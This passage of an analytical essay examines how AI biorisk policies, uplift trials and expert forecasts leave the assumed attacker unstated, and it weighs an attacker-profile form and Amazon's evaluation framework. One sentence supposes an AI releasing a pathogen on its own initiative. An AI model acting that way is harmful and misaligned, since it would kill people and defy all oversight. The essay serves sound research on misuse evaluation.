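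These policies also promise to test models under realistic conditions, which is hard to do when the attacker is described vaguely. Meta intends to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI tries to draw out about as much from a model as a determined attacker could. But as Zhang points out, what counts as realistic depends on the attacker. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 2% of its attempts. An attacker who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while an attacker who makes a hundred has about an 87% chance, provided that he can recognise a success. Testers who haven't decided which attacker they are imitating have no good reason to report one figure over the other.

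Google DeepMind's policy shows how much can depend on the choice of attacker. The company argues that the people a model would help most with these weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose as great a threat of model theft as a cybercrime syndicate. This is sensible if the attacker is a novice, but it gives no reassurance if he works for a state, because the people who would use the model are then also among those best able to steal it.

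Zhang looked only at published policies, so a company whose policy describes no attacker may still have detailed profiles in internal documents or test reports. He also notes that the best-represented companies mostly keep their models closed, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published almost nothing about attackers. These developers can't recall a model once it is released, so they arguably have the most need to decide in advance which attackers worry them.

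### Words that readers fill in for themselves

Part of the explanation may be that English makes it easy to discuss misuse without deciding who the misuser is. "Malicious actor" can mean a schoolboy or an intelligence service, so a writer can use the phrase without noticing that they haven't specified the attacker, and each reader can assume the one they already had in mind.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* gives the views of a dozen biosecurity specialists, including government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, on whether recent AI had changed their priorities. Only one, labelled Expert 7, clearly distinguishes between types of attacker. This expert thinks language models give lone actors and terrorist groups how-to information, like the internet "on steroids", while tools for engineering biology help more sophisticated programmes, mostly run by states, to enhance pathogens. Others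 refer to "malicious actors" or "bad actors", and several mention no attacker.

Two of the answers seem to contradict each other. Expert 5 calls ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" and thinks it poses no threat, because learning complex laboratory work from a language model is difficult. Expert 4 expects barriers to fall faster than he or she once thought. Expert 4 worries most about the barrier of not knowing which questions to ask, since most attackers don't know how to think about a biological weapon as a whole system.

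Both experts describe an attacker who lacks knowledge, but they differ over whether he lacks a plan or laboratory skill. Their words don't show that they have different attackers in mind. Naming the attacker as a novice wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but it would make clear that Expert 5's argument doesn't apply to a trained virologist, who doesn't need to learn laboratory work. Expert 5 does worry that design tools could make it too easy to get past the current screening of DNA orders, but again doesn't say who would use them.

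The experts often left the attacker unstated partly because the interviewers asked about priorities and remedies, not attackers. The answers are also old (one expert refers to Rishi Sunak as prime minister), and 80,000 Hours warns that some experts may have changed their minds.

The word "you" can leave the attacker unstated. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that it makes a stark difference "whether you can just type a question and get all the information synthesized" or are left "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces yourself. This describes well what a chatbot does for an amateur, but a state's scientists would probably find the pieces themselves.

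These sources show that the wording is often vague. The idea that readers fill in different attackers is a conjecture, because none of these sources includes data on whom readers pictured. Researchers could easily test it by showing people the same sentence about a "malicious actor" and asking whom they had pictured.

### The demand for sound threat models

People who call for more precision can also leave the attacker unstated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 50 specialists in Washington in June 2025. Participants wanted tests of AI models to "clarify assumptions about user access and limitations", and the federation concludes that policies should be tailored to different actors. Yet its first policy option is to measure uplift "in biologically relevant tasks", without specifying whose uplift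 to measure.

Aidan Peppin and colleagues make the most sustained demand for precision in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that nobody can say whether AI increases biological risk without a sound threat model and a reliable way to test it. They reviewed the research available in 2024, found much of it speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. They recommended studying the whole attack chain, focusing on models built for biology, and running properly controlled tests under realistic conditions.

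This was largely right as a criticism of the early experiments, since the first of them, by Soice and colleagues in 2023, had no control group. But neither of the two threat models that Peppin and colleagues examine specifies who the attacker is. In one, a language model helps "users" to gather information and plan. In the other, specialised biological software helps "malicious actors" to design something harmful. Both models do specify the kind of AI and the step it helps with, and Peppin and colleagues explicitly ask for detail about the AI.

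This matters for their conclusion. Peppin and colleagues argue that better information might leave the chance of an attack low, because an attacker also needs specialist training, a well-resourced laboratory and materials. They cite an estimate that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. These are serious obstacles for a student working alone. A state programme has already overcome them, so the argument can't show that a model adds little to such a programme. (The argument that a state already has the information would be a different one.)

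Their best recommendation, to study the whole chain, also requires choosing an attacker, because the chance of completing each step depends on who attempts it.

### Trials that enrol novices

Uplift trials often use novices, partly because they are cheap to recruit, as Richard Moulange remarked. There can be good reasons to study the weakest attackers, as Righetti does, but people summarising a result can easily omit a warning like his that other attackers need separate analysis.

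The participants in four early studies listed by Peppin and colleagues ranged from untrained students in the study by Soice and colleagues to biologists with PhDs in OpenAI's. Anthropic did not publish the number or expertise of the participants in another of the four, a test of Claude 3, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of attacker they resembled. From this evidence, Peppin and colleagues conclude that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that "an actor" could plan and carry out an attack. None of the four studies is known to have included anything like a state programme.

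*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides better evidence of how experts use a novice trial. It surveyed 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) about Active Site's trial before the results came out. The median respondent expected 12% of the novices with only the internet and 27% of those with AI to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

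Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered accidents and every kind of attacker. After learning the result of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

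Respondents could reasonably revise a forecast of total risk after a trial of novices, because novices contribute to the total. The important question is how large a share they contribute, and the published account does not indicate that anyone was asked this. The respondents' forecasts for an imagined repeat of the trial with newer models give some indication. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the participants with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if half did.

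Someone who thought that a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success, and that the rest didn't depend on it, would have answered 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. These figures are close to the medians, but that may be a coincidence, because a median combines many people's answers, and some of them may have treated the trial as evidence about what models can do for anyone. Still, the match suggests that it would have been worth adding a follow-up question about what share of the risk depends on novices' success.

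### Surveys that ask about total risk

An earlier survey, with which Righetti compared his own estimates, is a good test of how much a single figure can leave out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained some new ability. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

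Neither this announcement nor the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, mentions asking respondents which attacker they pictured. If the questionnaire included such a question, the headline figures don't use the answers. "Human-caused" probably doesn't even imply an attacker, since the institute used the same phrase to include laboratory accidents in the later survey by Parry and colleagues. That wording supports Righetti's suspicion that accidents inflated the starting figure here.

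Two experts could therefore both answer 0.3% and 1.5%, and appear to agree in the survey, while having different attackers in mind. One might attribute the whole increase to lone attackers who could now troubleshoot their experiments, and the other to state programmes that could work faster. The first would expect a developer's refusals to remove much of the added risk, while the second would expect them to remove very little.

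Some of the scenarios did specify who received the help. In one, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert's forecast was 1.25%. This was slightly lower than the forecast for a high score on a test, which is odd, because anyone who pictured only novices should have found the influenza scenario far more alarming. Perhaps the test made some experts think of more capable attackers, or of viruses worse than influenza. Experts may also have given similar figures to every alarming scenario, since several others produced increases of similar size. We can't tell from the published medians which of these explanations is right.

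An abstract can also leave out the attacker that the study specified. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, and then gives a forecast of 0.4% with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. In the announcement, the 0.4% belongs to the scenario about non-experts, where the forecast started from 1.25%, but a reader of the abstract would naturally conclude that these measures undo the rise to 1.5%. Refusals and screening might well stop most non-experts but would do much less against a state that can run its own model, so the 0.4% is a poor guide to a scenario that doesn't specify the attacker.

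Forecasters can answer more specific questions. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament that asked separately about states and other attackers, at two levels of harm. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports the median number of attacks that each group of forecasters expected by 2050.

| | Attacks with over 1,000 deaths | Attacks with over 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
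| Biorisk experts: non-state attackers | 2 | 0 |
| Biorisk experts: states | 1.4 | 0 |
| Superforecasters: non-state attackers | 1 | 0.038 |
| Superforecasters: states | 1 | 0.15 |

The superforecasters thought the two kinds of attacker were equally likely to kill 1,000 people, but they expected states to carry out about four times as many of the attacks that kill more than 100,000. The survey of 46 experts used that higher threshold. If its forecasters thought the same way, states would account for about four-fifths of the deliberate attacks in their starting figure. A model that helped only novices would then have to increase a small part of the risk enormously to raise the total fivefold. But the superforecasters made their estimates before ChatGPT was released, and the survey's forecasters may have been different people.

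The experts' median forecast was that no attack of either kind would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The later date may explain some of the gap. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to harm. If so, some forecasts of total risk may not assume any specific attacker. The experts may instead have had in mind a route that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

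This is only weak evidence about experts in general. The tournament had 14 biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey on extinction. But it gives a reason to doubt that people who state a total have first added up its parts.

### Secrecy

Biosecurity specialists worry about *information hazards*, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They have good reason to withhold methods and the names of particular agents, but the reasoning behind an estimate is sometimes withheld too. The organisers of the 2022 tournament kept their questions about catastrophe and extinction out of the main event because they feared what participants might write or discuss. Participants answered these questions in separate surveys, without giving reasons. Readers can therefore see that the experts' median estimate for the chance of a catastrophe from an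 engineered pathogen was 3%, but not what kind of attacker the experts had in mind.

Secrecy is a less convincing reason for leaving out the attacker. The same tournament's organisers asked openly about states and non-state groups, so they evidently saw no danger in naming either. Righetti published the size, training and budget of five types of attacker. Stating that a test concerns a science graduate working alone with $10,000 reveals nothing sensitive.

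Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion suggested making findings public and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. A description of the attacker could nearly always be made public, except when it came from intelligence about real people. An official who has read such intelligence may have a specific attacker in mind but be forbidden to say so, which would make the official's public warnings sound vaguer than the reasons behind them. Outsiders would find this hard to check, and none of these sources tests it.

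### What each profession knows

Virologists, terrorism scholars and intelligence analysts meet different people in their work, so each may picture the attacker they know best and see no need to describe that attacker to colleagues who picture the same one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

In the Washington discussion, several participants noted that older frameworks for biological risk implicitly assume that only a few well-resourced actors have dangerous capabilities. Many uplift trials have done nearly the opposite by enrolling beginners. A specialist trained on the older frameworks and a researcher who runs such trials could talk at length about "the threat" before noticing that they had different attackers in mind. Some participants stressed the risk that AI would lower the skill needed for an attack, while others stressed the risk that it would increase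 the harm an attack could do.

The survey by Parry and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between professions. The median virologist expected 30% of the novices to succeed with only the internet and 40% with AI. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results, and the biosecurity experts' estimates fell in between. The virologists overestimated the novices the most, although they know virology best. One possible reason is that the beginners a virologist meets are selected students with a supervisor close by. Parry and colleagues did not test that explanation, and with only 17 virologists the differences could be partly chance.

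The groups also disagreed about uplift in a way that depends on the baseline. The virologists expected AI to make success a third more likely, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. In percentage points, though, the virologists expected a slightly larger increase, ten against eight. A virologist and a superforecaster could therefore have argued about which of them was more worried without either saying how likely they thought novices were to succeed unaided.

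Expert 9, a specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours, complained that people from technology have a long history of oversimplifying how easy it is to misuse biology. The expert wanted discussions to include people who understand AI, people who understand biosecurity and people who understand "the actual security". Surveys don't always include that mix. Of the 46 experts behind the forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5%, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The most common fields of study were biology and then medicine, which together accounted for 72% of the group.

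The Forecasting Research Institute lists no category of participant for terrorism research or intelligence. Some of the biosecurity researchers may have had such experience, and the generalists had done well at forecasting geopolitics. The experts' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% therefore come mainly from people who know what the laboratory work involves but may know much less about who would want to do it.

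## Naming the attacker, and the disagreement that remains

Experts who suspect they are picturing different attackers could describe those attackers to each other. Zhang proposes a standard form for this, with grades for six attributes of the attacker and no mention of name, cause or nationality.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Uses ready-made services; runs his own copy of a model; builds tools around models; alters a model's weights; makes breakthroughs |
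| Prior knowledge of the field | None; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can work and troubleshoot independently; has complete mastery |
| Organisation | Up to four people doing everything; 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 with a central command; 100 or more with a lasting institution |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available; restricted or institutional; his own and purpose-built; large-scale |
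| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

Zhang based the tiers on earlier research where he could find it. For money, he used a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, he used 272 American terrorism cases, about a quarter of which took more than nine months to plan.

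On the form, prior knowledge means what the attacker knows before any help from AI, and legitimate access to a laboratory counts as infrastructure. A building manager with laboratory keys would therefore score low on knowledge and higher on infrastructure, whereas on a ladder he would have to occupy a single rung.

The top tiers are too broad to be much use for describing state attackers. Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet biological programme both spent more than $10 million, so they share the highest tier for money. A seven-month plot and a decades-long programme likewise share the highest tier for time. The form also omits intent and the need for secrecy, because Zhang built it around what attackers can do. A full threat model has to add both.

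### From a profile to a trial

Zhang completes the form for two invented attackers. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone and can use a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who want quick money from cyber attacks.

| Attribute | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | 2 | 3 |
| Prior knowledge | 3 | 2 |
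| Organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3 |
| Money | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 4 | 2 |

The tiers average 2.2 for the researcher and 2.5 for the criminals, so a single scale would put them close together. Zhang points out that the label "moderately capable actors" would hide the differences between them. The researcher has knowledge and time but little money, while the criminals have money and equipment but know little about their targets.

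A completed profile determines many of the design choices in an uplift trial. For the researcher, Zhang suggests recruiting people with PhDs or postdoctoral experience, not second-year undergraduates, and testing whether a model helps them plan, since they already have most of the knowledge. The researcher's other tiers imply that each participant should work alone for one to six months, with access to a shared laboratory and less than $1,000 to spend. For the criminals, he suggests several linked sessions that test whether a model speeds up research on a target. Their tiers imply that participants should work in small teams for no more than a week, with at least $50,000 to spend.

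The profile also affects what participants should receive at the start. If the attacker would already know how to do certain steps, Zhang suggests giving participants those steps, so that a failure there doesn't hide the model's help on other steps. He also wants to give participants time to get used to an unfamiliar set-up.

Applying the form to a past trial shows how closely its participants resembled the attacker people have in mind. Active Site's participants worked alone for eight weeks (tier 4 for time) in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped (at least tier 2 for infrastructure). An amateur working at home would usually have tier 1 infrastructure. Because the participants were given a laboratory, the trial could not show whether such an amateur could set one up.

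Zhang's examples suggest that the form will be hard to apply consistently. He describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer services, which fits tier 1, but assigns tier 2. He calls the criminals' skill "intermediate", his name for tier 2, but assigns tier 3. Giving several analysts the same description and comparing the tiers they choose would help show how serious this problem is.

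### Objections to the form

The form has five tiers for five of the attributes and four for infrastructure, so it allows 12,500 different attackers. Righetti reports in his post for METR that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. At that price, testing every profile would cost about $24 billion. Not every profile needs testing, because many are implausible (an institution of 100 people with less than $1,000, for example) and the form accepts ranges as well as single tiers. But Righetti suggests running only about two large trials a year at first, so most of the plausible profiles would still go untested. The form's main use is to record which attacker a trial covered.

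Smaller studies could cover more attacker profiles. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, from a Los Alamos team, argues that uplift studies should aim to describe how people work with a model instead of seeking statistical power. A study of ten people with a given profile might reveal where such people get stuck, but it could not show how much the model helps. Small studies are therefore better for deciding which profiles to test in a large trial than for replacing the trial.

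Righetti himself thinks the novice trial is informative about many threat models, because AI models' scores in different fields tend to be correlated. This is a good reason to expect that a model that becomes more useful to novices will also become more useful to experts. But the correlation is between the model's abilities, and a novice and an expert can have quite different bottlenecks.

A more basic worry is that a row of six numbers can make a guess look like a finding, since outside researchers have never observed most of the attackers they want to describe. Some of the data behind the tiers are also indirect. For cyber attacks, Zhang measures time by how long intruders stayed in a network before detection, which leaves out their preparation. The best reply is that every trial assumes an attacker anyway, because its participants are particular people working for a particular number of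 weeks. Writing the assumption down lets others dispute it, though it doesn't make the assumption more certain.

Attackers can also change tier. A group with money can hire a biologist, and a novice can study. In the trial of computer-based tasks by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang), novices with models outscored experts on several sets of problems, so using a model may move someone up the knowledge scale, at least for written work. The form partly allows for changes in tier by separating the equipment attackers already control from the money they could use to get more.

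Hiring also matters for the baseline. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of success with the internet alone, 30% if it hires a specialist, and 25% if it uses a model. A trial that compared the model with the internet would show a gain of 20 percentage points, even though the group would have a better chance with the specialist. The model would still be valuable if a specialist might report the group to the police. The baseline for a well-funded attacker should therefore account for what he could buy, and at what risk, as well as what he could look up.

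The most practically important objection is that testing the wrong profile could give false reassurance. A developer might test complete beginners, find no uplift, and release a model that greatly helps graduate students. A written profile makes this mistake easier to see, but a developer could also choose to profile an attacker who was sure to fail. Zhang proposes that developers publish their profiles in their safety policies and then report how each model's tests matched them. An outside body would check both, and a public register would record the profiles before anyone knew the results. The register would also show which attackers nobody had tested, though someone would still have to judge which of those gaps were dangerous.

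Zhang submitted the proposed form as a master's project at Tsinghua University in June 2026, and no published trial is known to have used it.

### A framework that fixes one attacker

Researchers at Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights took a different approach in July 2026. Their *Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives rules for defining one non-expert attacker in detail and testing a model against that profile. They tried it on an unreleased model by having more than 500 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

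The framework required participants in the biology group to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but not a biology degree. They planned as a lone attacker with $7,500. On Zhang's form, this attacker would be in tier 2 for knowledge, tier 1 for organisation and tier 2 for money. Time is harder to place because most participants had six hours, but the researchers told the specialists who graded the plans to remember that a real attacker might have weeks or months.

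Unlike Zhang's form, this framework has a rule for deciding when uplift is large enough to matter. A score has to rise by at least a tenth of its scale, and by more than chance would explain, both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use it to improve a plan they have already written. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then added safeguards for that domain, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the company repeated the tests.

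The researchers excluded people with no technical education because they think such people could not act on a model's advice and would fail at too many other steps. They excluded people with more training than the chosen attacker because such people can already plan an attack, so including them would confuse existing ability with uplift. This second argument is weak because a control group of equally trained people would separate the two. A better reason is that many safety policies set thresholds based on whether a model enables people who were not a threat before. But Anthropic's and Meta's policies also cover expert or well-resourced groups, and this study can't show whether a model has crossed the thresholds for those groups.

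### Holding the attacker fixed

Once experts have named an attacker, they can find out how much of their disagreement came from assuming different attackers. They should all judge uplift for the same attacker, task, baseline and harm, and see whether their verdicts still differ.

Suppose one expert says that a new model makes terrorism much more dangerous, and another says that it hardly matters. Someone then asks both about a science graduate who works alone at home for six months and tries to make a known virus. If both now say that the model raises his chance of success from 1% to 3%, they were probably picturing different attackers before. If one says it rises to 3% and the other says 1.1%, they disagree about the facts. If they agree on all the probabilities and the likely number of deaths, but only one of them wants to delay the model's release, they still disagree about values or about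 the downsides of a delay.

A single overall answer can still hide where experts disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that would help, in which experts estimate each part of a scenario, discuss their answers and then estimate again. The same group estimates every part, so anyone can compare the experts' answers step by step.

A team led by the organisation SaferAI used this kind of procedure for cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine specialists considered one fixed scenario and still disagreed after a discussion. Their estimates of uplift varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the result suggests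 that naming the attacker leaves large disagreements about how many such people there are and what they would do. The specialists also disagreed more about models that could solve harder problems, so the same procedure may not settle questions about future systems.

The team modelled nine scenarios and found no consistent tendency for AI to help either weaker or stronger attackers more. Much of that analysis used estimates from language models simulating experts, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

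Amazon's study also lets us compare two kinds of specialist, although its researchers did not design it for this purpose. Technical graders knew the science, while operational graders knew about terrorism, organised crime or security work. Both groups graded the same plans, written for the same attacker, and estimated each plan's overall chance of success. The table gives their average estimates for plans written with the model's help.

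| Type of plan | Delivers the weapon: technical graders | Delivers the weapon: operational graders | Causes mass casualties: technical graders | Causes mass casualties: operational graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% | 11% | 19% |
| Biological | 7% | 25% | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% | 21% | 21% |

The two groups nearly agreed about radiological plans. For biological plans, the operational graders thought mass casualties more than seven times as likely as the technical graders did. Every plan came with the same attacker, so the two groups could not have been picturing different ones. The operational graders may simply have missed scientific mistakes. They may also have assumed that the science would work, since the researchers had told them to judge only the non-scientific side of each individual step. The gap is large enough to suggest that an expert's profession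 can matter a good deal even when the attacker is named.

### What the forecasters agreed on

The survey by Parry and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because all 77 respondents predicted the results of the same trial with the same kind of novice. Even so, the median virologist expected almost four times as many novices to succeed without AI as the median superforecaster did. This gap can only reflect different beliefs about what novices can do.

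Superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least. Parry and colleagues scored respondents on 12 questions, and the top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The differences between the groups' predictions of the main result were not statistically significant. But when the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the groups' median predictions kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time.

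Respondents' forecasts moved closer together after they learned the trial's result. In the second survey, the median respondent expected 7% of the novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and half of respondents gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. They expected the figure to reach only 11% by 2030. Their forecasts of a large outbreak also fell into a much narrower range than before. However, respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may have moved towards the group instead of responding to the evidence.

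Differences in how well respondents understood what novices can do explained little of their disagreement about total risk. In the first survey, the middle half of all respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's result, the middle half still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a 70-fold range. The median for these 15 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, and it fell to 0.10% after they learned the result.

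Those 15 people had similar and fairly accurate beliefs about one attacker, so most of their disagreement must have come from elsewhere. Some may have been thinking about states or accidents, and others may have differed over how many people want to cause an outbreak. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because its question about outbreaks did not specify an attacker. Asking the same people separately about a lone novice, a terrorist group, a state and an accident would have helped a lot.

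Nobody has yet run that experiment, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement naming the attacker would remove. Zhang mentions a rough precedent from finance, where six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social conduct often disagree. Researchers traced 38% of the divergence to the agencies' choosing different attributes to rate. Experts on AI misuse may not follow the same pattern, but the example shows that a shared definition can remove a substantial part of a dispute and still leave most of it.

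Righetti's reviewers point the same way, since their estimates varied widely even though they all considered his lone attacker.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

SecureBio's researchers and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still disagree about how fast a novice can learn. A trial could test both views if it gave people with little knowledge an empty room, a budget, and six months or more to work on a harmless project. Each side would have to predict how many participants would succeed, as the forecasters did for Active Site. The trial would be expensive and many people would probably drop out, but it requires no new method.

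The number of people who intend harm is much harder to establish. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* cites a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. Only 23 led to an agent's use, and none caused 100 casualties. The database also has 387 chemical and 42 radiological plots. These figures support the view that serious intent is rare, but the database can include only plots that somebody discovered. It also can't count people who wanted to try but thought the work was beyond them, and they are the people whose behaviour a better model might change.

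No ethical trial could measure how many such people there are. Government records of unpublished cases could narrow the range of estimates. Evidence of how many users ask AI models for this kind of help could also narrow it, although curious people and researchers ask similar questions.

### Disputes about what matters

Better data would not settle how to compare frequent small harms with rare large ones. Suppose one model helps petty attackers cause 100 extra deaths every year. Another adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Both add 100 expected deaths a year, so a calculation based on expected deaths treats them as equally bad.

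Some people would give the epidemic more weight because a society might not recover from it. Others would rather prevent deaths that are nearly certain than deaths that depend on a very small and doubtful probability. The second preference is partly a factual judgment, because it depends on how much someone trusts the probability estimate. But two people who trusted it equally could still disagree about which model to restrict first.

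Righetti counts expected deaths. His main scenario adds 12,000 a year, which he equates with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. This makes the risk easy to compare with the cost of safeguards, but it also assumes that a death in a catastrophe counts the same as any other. A critic could reject that assumption while accepting every probability in his model.

Values can also enter earlier, when researchers decide which harms to count. Amazon's scenarios cover chemical, biological and radiological attacks intended to cause 100 or more casualties. Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about epidemics with more than 100,000. The cut-off affects which attackers are plausible. A lone amateur is a more plausible cause of 100 casualties than of 100,000 deaths, and the superforecasters of 2022 expected states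 to carry out most attacks that kill more than 100,000 people.

An expert who cares mainly about the worst outcomes has a reason to think about states, while one who cares mainly about the most likely outcomes has a reason to think about individuals. The two may agree completely when asked about a lone novice, but the first will say that she was worried about a different attacker.
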